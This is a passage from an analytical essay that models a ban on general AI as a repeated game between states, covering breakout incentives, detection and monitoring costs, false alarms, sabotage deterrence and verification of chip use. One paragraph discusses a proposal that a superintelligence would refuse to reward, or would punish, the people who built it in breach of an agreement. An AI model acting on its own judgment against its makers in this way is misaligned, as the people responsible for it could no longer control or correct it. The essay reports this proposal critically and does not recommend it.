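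The folk theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it applies to games in which every round offers the same choices and payoffs. In a stochastic game, what the players do in one round can change the game they face in the next. Theorists have proved folk theorems for many stochastic games, but according to *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014), their assumptions exclude games with several absorbing states (situations the players can never leave) whose payoffs differ. A ban on general AI could end in at least three such states, with one country dominant, the other dominant, or both ruined.

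### When AGI could arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues raise the same problem in their RAND paper and build a repeated game around it. In each round, two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives in that round, the countries get the payoffs of the one-round game, and the game ends. With probability p it does not arrive, and each country gets an interim return from its progress so far and plays again. The interim returns, relabelled here to avoid a clash with T, C, R and S, are:

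- m for each country if both stay at the baseline pace
- u for a country that accelerates alone
- b for each country if both accelerate

Suppose both countries follow grim trigger, staying at the baseline pace until one accelerates and then both accelerating until AGI arrives. Neither gains by accelerating first if

c + p(m − b)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(u − b).

The left-hand side is the violator's loss. The violator will bear the shared cost c when AGI arrives, and until then it gets b instead of m in each round, for an average of p/(1 − p) rounds. The right-hand side is the violator's gain in the round of the violation, which is a better chance of coming first if AGI arrives in that round and a higher interim return if it does not.

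This example uses the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, and adds illustrative interim returns of m = 0.3, u = 0.4 and b = 0.2. If p is 0.9, the violator loses 1.9 and gains 0.38, so the countries can sustain restraint. If p is 0.2, it loses 1.025 and gains 1.64, so they cannot. The threshold is p = 0.5. As p approaches zero, the condition for sustaining restraint approaches the single-round condition, c > (0.5 − x)(A − B), and repetition no longer helps.

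A round is again the time a rival needs to notice a violation and respond. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in any given month, p would be 0.9 if the rival took one month and 0.48 if it took seven.

Abraham and colleagues keep p the same whatever the countries do. In their model, accelerating makes a country more likely to reach AGI first but does not make AGI arrive sooner, whereas a breakout from a ban would make it arrive sooner.

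### Detection has to come before success

The following model, worked out here and not taken from the literature, makes success depend on a breakout. State A starts a secret programme while State B keeps the ban. In each period, one of three things happens:

- The programme succeeds, with probability h. A gets T in that period and every later one.
- If the programme does not succeed, B detects it with probability q. B starts racing, and both get R from then on.
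- Otherwise A gets C for the period, as if it had complied, and the programme continues.

If V is the value of the programme to A, then

V = [hT + (1 − h)qR]/(1 − δ) + (1 − h)(1 − q)(C + δV).

A keeps the ban if C/(1 − δ), the value of complying forever, is at least V. Putting C/(1 − δ) in place of V on both sides gives the point at which A is indifferent, and the condition simplifies to h(T − C) ≤ q(1 − h)(C − R), or

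q(1 − h)/h ≥ (T − C)/(C − R).

The discount factor has cancelled out, so a patient state and an impatient one make the same choice. While the programme is running, A gets what it would have got by complying. When the programme ends, A either gains T − C or loses C − R in every period from then on. Discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

The chance that B detects the programme before it succeeds is q(1 − h)/[h + q(1 − h)]. A keeps the ban if this chance is at least the temptation ratio, (T − C)/(T − R). In the running example, the lowest chance of timely detection that will deter a breakout is therefore 0.318, the same number as the least weight a state had to give to the next round under grim trigger. Here, greater patience cannot make up for a lower chance of detection. The table shows how likely detection must be in each period.

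| Chance of success per period (h) | Detection needed (q), T = 3.2 | Detection needed (q), T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 26% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 56% |
| 20% | 12% | impossible |
| 50% | 47% | impossible |

With T at 3.2, the ban can deter an attempt that has a 68% chance of succeeding, because A would lose about twice as much from a race as it would gain from success. With T at 10, the ban deters an attempt only if detection comes before success at least 83% of the time. If the programme has more than a 17% chance of succeeding in each period, the ban cannot deter it, even if the rival is certain to detect any programme that has not yet succeeded.

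### How patience can favour conflict

The discount factor cancels only because the secret programme costs nothing to run. Suppose that A has to pay k in each period of the attempt. It then keeps the ban if

h(T − C) − q(1 − h)(C − R) ≤ (1 − δ)k.

If h is 0.2, q is 0.05 and k is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.08 and A complies only if its discount factor is 0.84 or less. A state with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep this ban, and one with 0.9 would break it. A breakout is like an investment because A pays for the programme now and enjoys the gain forever, so a more patient state has more reason to attempt one. If detection is likely enough to make the left-hand side negative, A complies however patient it is.

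Economists had already found this effect in models of war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that two sides can fight even when neither has misjudged the other and both would gain in the short run from settling. Winning a war makes a side stronger afterward, so a side that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, had earlier found that the outcome of a long conflict is more wasteful when the rivals value the future more or when their resources can grow faster.

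McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, reduce the argument to one formula. Two rivals can share a prize in every period, but each has to keep paying for arms to hold on to its share. A conflict destroys part of the prize once. The loser then drops out for good, and the winner keeps everything and no longer needs arms. The rivals fight if their discount factor is above

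damage / (damage + both sides' spending on arms).

McBride and Skaperdas tested this on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each student in a pair spent 30 points on arms, and the pair could either split a 100-point prize or let a random draw pick a permanent winner, which destroyed 30 points of the prize. With these numbers, the draw was worth more than splitting if the chance of another round was above one third. When the game was certain to end after one round, splitting was worth 20 points to each student and the draw was worth 5 on average. With a 75% chance of another round each time, splitting was worth 80 and the draw 155. Students chose the draw far more often when the chance of another round was 50% or 75% than when it was zero.

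The settlement in this model is an armed peace, in which both sides keep spending to stay ready for war. A ban would resemble it if each state had to spend heavily on watching its rivals and keeping its own researchers and chips ready for a race. If the ban required less spending, a state would save less by winning the race. McBride and Skaperdas also allow that full disarmament might be another equilibrium over some range of discount factors, so they show that patience can't be relied on to help a ban, but not that it always harms one.

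Root finds something similar for the competition between the United States and China. Repeating the single-round game of mutual sabotage makes the competition worse, and so do "wonder weapons" based on AGI breakthroughs and the option of a pre-emptive strike. This is consistent with the folk theorem, under which patient players can still race.

### Would the other state really race?

In the breakout model, B starts racing as soon as it detects A's programme. Gan asks whether it would want to. In Gan's model, a state that has begun a breakout is committed to finishing it, so B cannot restore the ban by racing. It can only choose between R, a contested race, and S, waiting while A finishes alone. Racing would win back a share of the strategic control that general AI brings, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. Proposition 3 in Gan's paper states that B will race only if

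(chance of surviving the race) × (value of B's share of control) > (extra cost of development) + (added risk of catastrophe) × (value of survival apart from control).

The four payoffs of the running example come from more basic numbers. Full control is worth 4, and each state would get half of it in a race. Survival without control is worth 1. Developing general AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one state develops it and 40% if both do. The left-hand side is therefore 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. B would race, and the difference of 0.4 is the gap between R and S.

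Suppose a race becomes more dangerous while the risk from a lone breakout stays at 20%. Once the risk in a race passes 53%, B would rather wait than race. At 60%, for example, a race is worth 0.4 to B and waiting is still worth 0.6. The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, in which each state does best by moving first and leaving the other to give way. Inspections could not save the ban, because B would do nothing about a breakout even after learning of it.

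This requires a lone breakout to look much safer than a race. If the risk of a lone breakout passed 34%, T would fall below 2.5 and A would no longer want to break out. If both risks rose by the same number of percentage points, from 20% for a lone breakout and 40% for a race, A would stop wanting to break out when the risk in a race reached 54%, before B's threat failed at 60%. So the ban is most vulnerable if governments believe that one careful developer would probably be safe and two hurried ones probably would not. Someone who wants to lead the only project has an obvious motive to believe this.

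Gan also tries the much higher risks of a published scenario, in which a race begun at the start of a pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leading country would rather wait than race in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. But both countries continue safety research during the pause, and after 6.1 months a race is survivable enough to make the threat of racing credible. In that scenario, the agreement is weakest at the beginning, when fear of general AI would presumably be greatest.

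### Force against a violator

Sabotage or a military strike could stop a breakout before it succeeded, without anyone having to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them. The Protective Actions in the draft by Scher and colleagues would do the same to enforce a treaty.

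How well the strike deters violations depends on the payoff it leaves the violator. If that payoff is X instead of R, the chance of detection before success must be at least (T − C)/(T − X). With X at zero, this threshold is 22% instead of 32% in the running example, and 75% instead of 83% if T is 10. Harsher punishment lowers the threshold less when the prize, T, is large, because the threshold then depends mostly on the prize. If sabotage only wrecks the programme and returns the violator to the ban, X equals C and the violator loses nothing by trying. Such sabotage would not discourage the next attempt, so it would have to succeed every time.

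B must also be willing to strike. Suppose a strike either restores the ban or starts a war. If B values the war at zero, it should prefer striking to racing when the strike has more than a 40% chance of restoring the ban. If it values the war at −10, the chance must be above 88%. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the case for MAIM as requiring the United States to back down in the face of Chinese sabotage rather than risk a third world war. That is a guess about how a government would behave in an unprecedented crisis, and China would have to make the same guess before acting.

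Still, B could strike without building a dangerous system of its own. If B feared general AI more than war, the threat of a strike could therefore deter a breakout where the threat to race could not.

Some strategists at RAND would rather not depend on such threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. They do not propose to restrict development, but their measures would also matter under a ban. If B could withstand A's breakout, A would gain less from it, and with T below 2.5 it would gain nothing. But B would also have less reason to respond. If preparation raised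 S above 1.0 while T stayed above 2.5, A would still be tempted to break out and B would no longer race.

### Punishing the winner afterwards

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a punishment that could follow even a successful breakout. States and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by it, and the superintelligence itself would be the enforcer. If it shared human values, it would understand treachery and could refuse to reward the people who had built it in breach of a promise, or could punish them. Its makers could hardly hide the agreement from it, since the text would probably be in its training data. If it did not share human values, they would have been foolish to build it.

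The threat can deter a breakout even if it isn't certain to work. In the running example, a 22% chance that the system would take everything from the violator would make a breakout worth no more than compliance, even with no risk of detection. If T were 10, the chance would have to be 75%.

But a violator would be trying to build a third kind of system, one that obeys its makers and ignores promises made to anyone else. Manheim accepts that this is possible but replies that such a system would not be trustworthy, so building it would defeat its makers' purpose. A government confident in its engineers might disagree, and it would also be the government most likely to attempt a breakout. The threat would therefore have the least effect on the most likely violators. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at the margin, and it would at least take little effort to make.

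### Reducing the head start

A ban could also be designed so that a violator gets little from moving first. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", study AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been used for or block forbidden uses. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If r is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first violator wins if it does not, then neither state gains by cheating when

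U(1 − r)w < 1.

With U at 1.5 and r at 10%, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, the agreement is stable if the first violator's chance of winning is below 74%. If U is 2, the limit falls to 56%, unless the risk of catastrophe is also higher. At a risk of 33%, it is back to about 75%. When r is above 1 − 1/U, or one third for U = 1.5, even certain victory is not worth the risk. (Aarne and Petrie give this last threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from their inequality.)

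Chips that block forbidden work could make the agreement less stable than chips that only report how they have been used. With chips that only report, a state could cheat, but its rival could respond quickly with unrestricted chips of its own, and Aarne and Petrie expect the violator's chance of winning to stay fairly close to 50%. Chips that block forbidden work would make cheating harder. But if one state found a way around the block, perhaps a software flaw that unlocked many chips at once, its rivals' chips would still be restricted and its head start could be much larger.

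Reporting alone also has a drawback. Both sides would keep large stocks of chips that they could turn to forbidden work overnight, so a collapse of the agreement could start an extremely fast and dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger might discourage cheating. In their model it can only discourage it, because the state left behind gets nothing by waiting and so always responds. But Gan's condition suggests that if the race looked dangerous enough, a state that found its rival cheating might decide not to respond, and a rival that foresaw this could cheat safely.

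Fewer chips on both sides would slow both a breakout and the rival's response to it. In the breakout model, halving the chance of success in each period roughly halves the chance of detection needed to deter a breakout. This assumes that a smaller programme is as easy to find as a large one and that the rival can still catch up after finding it.

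## How good must monitoring be?

In the breakout model, a ban can deter a secret programme only if the chance of finding it in time is at least the temptation ratio, which is 0.318 in the running example. That model doesn't include the cost of monitoring. Gan adds it and asks whether two countries would both pay for enough monitoring to deter each other.

### The price of catching a breakout

Gan's agreement game has one round of decisions, and its outcome is final. The table shows how the four payoffs follow from Gan's values for survival (1), full control (4), risk and cost. The two countries share control equally both under a ban and in a race, and Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% even under a ban.

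| Outcome | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Survival + control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban (C) | 0.9 | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout (T) | 0.8 | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race (R) | 0.6 | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Restraint while the rival breaks out (S) | 0.8 | 1 + 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what survives, minus development costs. Replacing a race with a ban raises a country's payoff by 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development costs.

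The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, each pays ηm, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. While one country is advancing in secret, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. A finding helps only if it comes within the response window of w months, which happens with probability 1 − e^(−mw).

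A violator gets R if the other country finds out in time and T if it does not. It does no better than by complying if

e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

With a window of 12 months, the rate is 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, a first finding would take 31 months on average, but it has a 32% chance of coming within 12 months. That 32% is the temptation ratio again, because the violator still stands to gain T − C or lose C − R.

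Each country gains C − R from the ban and will not pay more than that for monitoring, so the monitoring level m can be at most (C − R)/η. Gan sets η at 27, so the ceiling is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The two countries can agree on a ban and keep it only if the level needed for deterrence is no higher than this ceiling (Gan, Proposition 4). The level needed here is lower, but each country has to spend 0.86 on monitoring, more than half of the 1.5 it gains from the ban.

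The ban can easily fail the test under less favourable assumptions. If monitoring cost twice as much, the ceiling would fall to 0.0278 and the ban could not begin. The ban would also fail if the response window were shorter than 6.9 months, and Gan expects the window to shrink as a pause goes on. With T at 10, deterrence would require 0.149 findings a month and cost each country 4.0, more than the 1.5 it would gain.

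### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

With 0.0319 findings a month, a country that attempts a breakout still has a 68% chance of success. Monitoring at that rate is enough to deter a government that values the outcomes as Gan assumes and calculates correctly. But a government might put a higher value on control, or overrate its ability to keep a secret. An agency or company might also act without its government's approval.

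If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, a breakout's chance of success has to be much lower. Holding it to 10% would take ln(10)/12, or 0.192 findings a month, which is six times the level needed for deterrence and would cost each country 5.2. At the ceiling of 0.0556, the most monitoring these two countries would pay for, a breakout would still succeed 51% of the time. For them to accept the stricter standard, the unit cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70%. Gan's figure for that cost is an illustration, like the payoffs, but the gap between deterrence and prevention doesn't depend on the cost figure.

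### When an alarm may be false

Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both countries see it, but real evidence would often be ambiguous. For example, a large new electricity supply might serve a forbidden project or an ordinary data centre.

Cartels have the same problem. Their members agree to keep output low and prices high, but each can profit by secretly selling more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak. The cartel can survive if its members respond to any price below a set level by competing for several periods and then cooperating again.

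In this equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that a low price must be due to weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't trigger one.

For a ban, let a be the chance of an alarm in a round when both states comply, and b the chance when one of them breaks the ban. After an alarm, the two states race for a while. L is what each loses by this, valued at the start of the race. A violator gains T − C at once and raises the chance of punishment in the next round from a to b. The threat deters it if

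δ(b − a)L ≥ T − C.

Monitoring deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes an alarm more likely, because a state that complies also risks a false alarm. If an alarm were equally likely whether or not a state cheated, even the harshest punishment would not deter cheating.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a violation sets off an alarm half the time, and the states race for N rounds after an alarm before restoring the ban. If D stands for 1 + δ + … + δᴺ⁻¹, the loss is

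L = D(C − R)/(1 + δaD).

With a 5% chance of a false alarm, a race of one round gives L = 1.44. The left-hand side of the condition is then 0.9 × 0.45 × 1.44, or 0.58, which is less than the 0.7 that a violator gains. With a race of two rounds, the left-hand side rises to 1.06, so the condition holds.

| Chance of a false alarm per round | Shortest race that deters | Share of rounds spent racing | Average payoff to an honest state |
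|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 rounds | 0% | 2.50 |
| 5% | 2 rounds | 9% | 2.38 |
| 10% | 2 rounds | 17% | 2.28 |
| 20% | 3 rounds | 38% | 2.01 |
| 30% | 19 rounds | 85% | 1.45 |

If the false alarm rate exceeds about 31%, no race is long enough to deter a violation. At 5%, two honest states would keep the ban for 20 rounds on average, race for two, and start again. Grim trigger would also deter violations, but the first false alarm would end the ban permanently, lowering the average payoff to 2.03. If T is 10 and monitoring misses half of all violations but raises no false alarms, even a permanent race could not deter a violation.

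These figures assume that the states can stop racing. If each race had a one in five chance of producing general AI, two states that never cheated could expect about 100 rounds of the ban before false alarms destroyed it.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general method for such games. It splits a player's expected payoff into a payoff now and a promised payoff from the rest of the game. The promise depends on the signal that everyone sees. A set of payoffs is self-generating if players can achieve each payoff in it using only promises from the same set. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff.

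They also found solutions with a "bang-bang" property, in which the players need only extreme promises. In their earlier work on cartels, firms either restart the best equilibrium after each period or switch to the worst. Pearce explained why in a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Firms that punish more signals, but more mildly, usually do worse, because the extra signals distinguish good behaviour from bad less reliably.

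The alarm condition shows how much this could matter to a ban. The punishment L has to be at least (T − C)/[δ(b − a)]. Honest states suffer it with probability a, one round later, so false alarms cost each of them at least

a(T − C)/(b − a)

per round. Suppose strong evidence turns up in 1% of honest rounds and 30% of rounds with a violation, while evidence of any kind turns up in 11% and 70%. If the states punish on any evidence, they lose at least 0.13 a round. If they wait for strong evidence, the loss can be as low as 0.02, although the punishment has to be about twice as severe. Greater patience does not reduce this minimum, because the discount factor has dropped out. States could reduce it if the evidence pointed to one of them, since the suspect could then compensate the other instead of both having to race.

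Investigation can also turn weak evidence into strong evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings by asking for clarification, then investigating the suspect site, then using more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the suspect shut down its clusters during the investigation. These steps would prevent some needless races, but they would also use up part of the response window. If an inquiry took three of Gan's 12 months, the monitoring needed for deterrence would rise by a third, from 0.0319 to 0.0426 findings a month.

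Aarne and Petrie point out that after finding one secret data centre, other states would wonder how many more there were. They suggest that the violating state could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust.

### When each side has its own evidence

When an alarm is public, both states know it has gone off and what should follow. Under a ban, much of the evidence would come from national intelligence services, and each government would see different evidence.

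Suppose each state's service has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, independently of the other's. Both services would have a false alarm in 0.25% of rounds, and exactly one would in 9.5%. If State A restarted its programme in response to an alarm that State B had not seen, B could not tell whether A was punishing a supposed violation or breaking the ban itself.

Private evidence also weakens the reason to punish. If A believes that B is following the agreed strategy, A should conclude that its own alarm is false. A would still race after a public alarm, because it would expect B to race, but after a private alarm it expects B to go on complying and might prefer to say nothing. If B expects A to say nothing, B has less to fear from cheating.

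The two governments could avoid this by sharing what they know, but each might doubt the other's honesty. A government that shares its evidence may also reveal how it was obtained and lose the source. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each verify compliance independently. They would not need to trust a common inspector, but conflicting evidence would be more likely.

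### What inspectors might learn

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider a security risk that they think has prevented most arms control. An inspector who can see that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In this model, State A monitors State B, which could arm in secret. A deal must let A detect cheating without revealing too much about B's weaknesses. If inspection reveals too much, A will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If inspection reveals nothing useful except whether B is complying, some level of monitoring can always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. But if B's security falls quickly as transparency rises, there may be no level of inspection that satisfies both states.

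Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three settings:

- Iraq obstructed weapons inspections in the 1990s mainly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have put the regime at serious risk.
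- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. They never limited armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.
- In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty of 1987 succeeded with narrower ones. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

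The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks would have less to object to if thorough inspection were safe.

Their model suggests that the trade-off is severe when a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one and takes place alongside other secrets. Both conditions hold in a data centre, where the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a legal one, and the same building may hold trained models, unpublished algorithms, users' data and military work. An inspector who copied an algorithm could also bring their own country closer to a breakout. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and the inspectors they propose would at first need continuing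 physical access to the chips.

A large data centre, like a battleship under construction, can be seen from the outside, so a rule about how many chips a state may own would be easier to check safely than a rule about how it uses them. Baker and colleagues note that checking a cap on ownership requires only a search for undeclared clusters. But a cap low enough to rule out general AI might also rule out much legal use of AI. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar choice in the interwar years, when the powers could have made their armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones.

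### What verification could detect

The most detailed recent survey is the one by Baker and colleagues, from July 2025. They describe six ways of checking how states use large numbers of AI chips:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
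- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think each of these could, with enough development, become a largely independent check on compliance. Together they could show whether declared training runs matched the developer's description and whether a state had undeclared clusters. To protect secrets, a test could run on a computer that both sides had secured and report only whether the developer had passed, much like the sensor at the missile factory. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with the AI company Anthropic.

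The technical methods were not ready in 2025. Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade methods based on chips, external devices and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need less preparation, but nobody knows how often they would catch a government determined to cheat. In November 2026, Gan still treated the technical effectiveness of AI inspections as an open question.

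Baker and colleagues also cover only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They do not claim that their methods would reliably detect anything smaller. The draft treaty sets a much lower limit, barring any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. A search that could find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips might miss one of 100. How much that matters depends on what a state could build with 100 chips.

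No one has published an estimate of the chance of catching a secret programme, so it is hard to say whether current methods would meet Gan's 32%. A verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 60% chance of noticing misuse of declared chips but only a 20% chance of finding hidden ones, the figure to compare with 32% would be 20%.

Using several independent methods to look for the same violation would make detection more likely. Three methods that each had a 20% chance of detecting it would together have a 49% chance. But if each also had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 6%. Adding methods can therefore make a ban harder to break, but it can also make the ban more likely to end by mistake unless the states wait for one method to confirm another.

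Time may be the most serious limit on monitoring an indefinite ban. Violations get easier as chips and algorithms improve, so Baker and colleagues conclude that preventing them indefinitely is "likely unviable". They see verification mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences. States could gain more time by restricting chip production and some research on algorithms, but this would have considerable downsides.

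## What happens when the gain from breaking the ban changes over time?

Cheaper training would make violations harder to detect and more rewarding. A ban that is stable today could therefore fail later even if no government became less patient or less honest.

The temptation ratio, (T − C)/(T − R), depends on three payoffs, and any of them could change during a ban that lasted for decades. The table starts with the running example, then adds three invented changes one at a time, with the payoffs recalculated after each using Gan's formulas. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

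| Year | What has changed | T | C | R | Temptation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.318 |
| 5 | General AI costs half as much to develop | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.500 |
| 10 | Strategic control is worth 6 instead of 4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.563 |
| 15 | The risk of catastrophe rises to 35% for a lone breakout and 60% for a race | 4.15 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.254 |

Cheaper development adds 0.4 to both T and R, so a state gains more by breaking out and loses less in the race that follows as punishment. A higher value of control raises C, because each state keeps half of the control under a ban, but it raises T by more. Suppose both states have a discount factor of 0.463, the earlier figure for a 5% discount rate, a 10% yearly chance that the relationship ends and a five-year response. The ban then holds in year 0 and fails in year 5. By year 15 the payoffs would support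 a ban again, but the original ban might already have collapsed.

Comparing the discount factor with the ratio in this way assumes that both states expect today's payoffs to last. If they expect the payoffs to change, a state keeps the ban at date t when

Tₜ − Cₜ ≤ δ(Cₜ₊₁ − Rₜ₊₁) + δ²(Cₜ₊₂ − Rₜ₊₂) + …

The left-hand side is today's gain from cheating, and the right-hand side is what the violator would lose in later rounds. If both states foresee a date when the ban will fail, the terms after that date drop out of the right-hand side, and the ban may fail sooner.

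### A temptation that comes and goes

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies this question in cartels whose demand varies over time. In the 1984 working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, N firms observe current demand and then set their prices. If they all charge the monopoly price, each earns a profit of Π. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins the whole market and earns almost NΠ, so it gains almost (N − 1)Π by cheating. This gain rises with current demand. If any firm cheats, all firms sell at cost from then on. The profit the cheater loses as a result depends only on expected future demand, which is the same in a boom as in a slump, so cooperation is hardest to sustain in a boom.

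The cartel does best to lower its price in a boom, just enough that undercutting is no longer profitable. If the firms can choose only between full cooperation and open competition, they compete whenever demand is high. They then have less future cooperation to lose, so the threat of ending it is weaker in other periods too.

For a ban, a boom might be a scientific breakthrough that briefly makes general AI look within reach. Suppose that in each round T is 3.2 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, and that the discount factor is 0.784. A violator loses at most 1.5 in every later round, which is worth about 5.4 today. That loss outweighs the gain of 0.7 from violating when T is 3.2, but not the gain of 7.5 when T is 10, so the ban fails in the first round with a breakthrough. If T were always at its average of 3.88, a discount factor of 0.48 would be enough to sustain the ban.

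States could copy the cartel by loosening the rules in such a round to reduce the gain from cheating. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body adjust the limits on training. But while a cartel can raise its price again after the boom, states cannot unlearn what they learned from a larger training run. And since nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, even a small concession might permit the kind of system the ban is meant to prevent.

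The evidence from real cartels is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it found that prices moved against the business cycle more in industries with high profit margins, as the theory predicts.

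### When power is about to shift

A lasting change in power causes a different problem, because the state that grows stronger may no longer want the old bargain. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that such a change can start a war even when both sides know everything about each other and could both do better by settling.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 in every round, and their discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war gives the winner all the benefits permanently but destroys a fifth of them. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and will have a 70% chance from the next round on. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 and the rising state 2.4.

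If they wait, the rising state can get 5.6 by fighting in the next round, so it will accept no less then, which leaves the declining state at most 4.4. Even if the rising state gave up all of this round's benefits, the declining state would end up with only 1 + 0.9 × 4.4, or 4.96. The declining state therefore attacks. Both would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35 in the declining state's favour, worth 6.5 to it and 3.5 to the rising state, but the rising state would have no reason to honour that split once it was strong.

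When states are very patient, the declining side attacks if the expected rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the benefits that survives a war, exceeds the share the war destroys. Here the rise would have to exceed 25 percentage points. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* extends the model to shifts that last many periods and finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war.

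A leading state under a ban could be in the declining state's position. If it expected its lead to stop protecting it, it might break the ban or attack its rival's data centres while it was still ahead. The rival might sincerely promise never to exploit its later strength, but no court could hold the rival's next government to that promise.

Powell also considers concessions that themselves shift power, such as giving up territory. A series of small concessions need not lead to war, but a single one that shifts power abruptly can, such as giving up a mountain pass. This favours dismantling AI programmes in small, matched steps. Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged approach, though mainly for political reasons.

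### The agreement clock

Power could also shift under a ban that everyone obeyed, because computer chips would keep accumulating. Gan calls the result an "agreement clock".

In Gan's example, a leading country freezes its AI at the level where it can automate machine-learning engineering, and a follower six months behind freezes its AI just short of that level. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from the leader's more advanced work. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

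Installed computing power doubles every six months, even while both countries comply. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only every 12 months. A secret programme that starts later must make the same amount of progress but has more computing power, so it catches up sooner. The response window in the monitoring game is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

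| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
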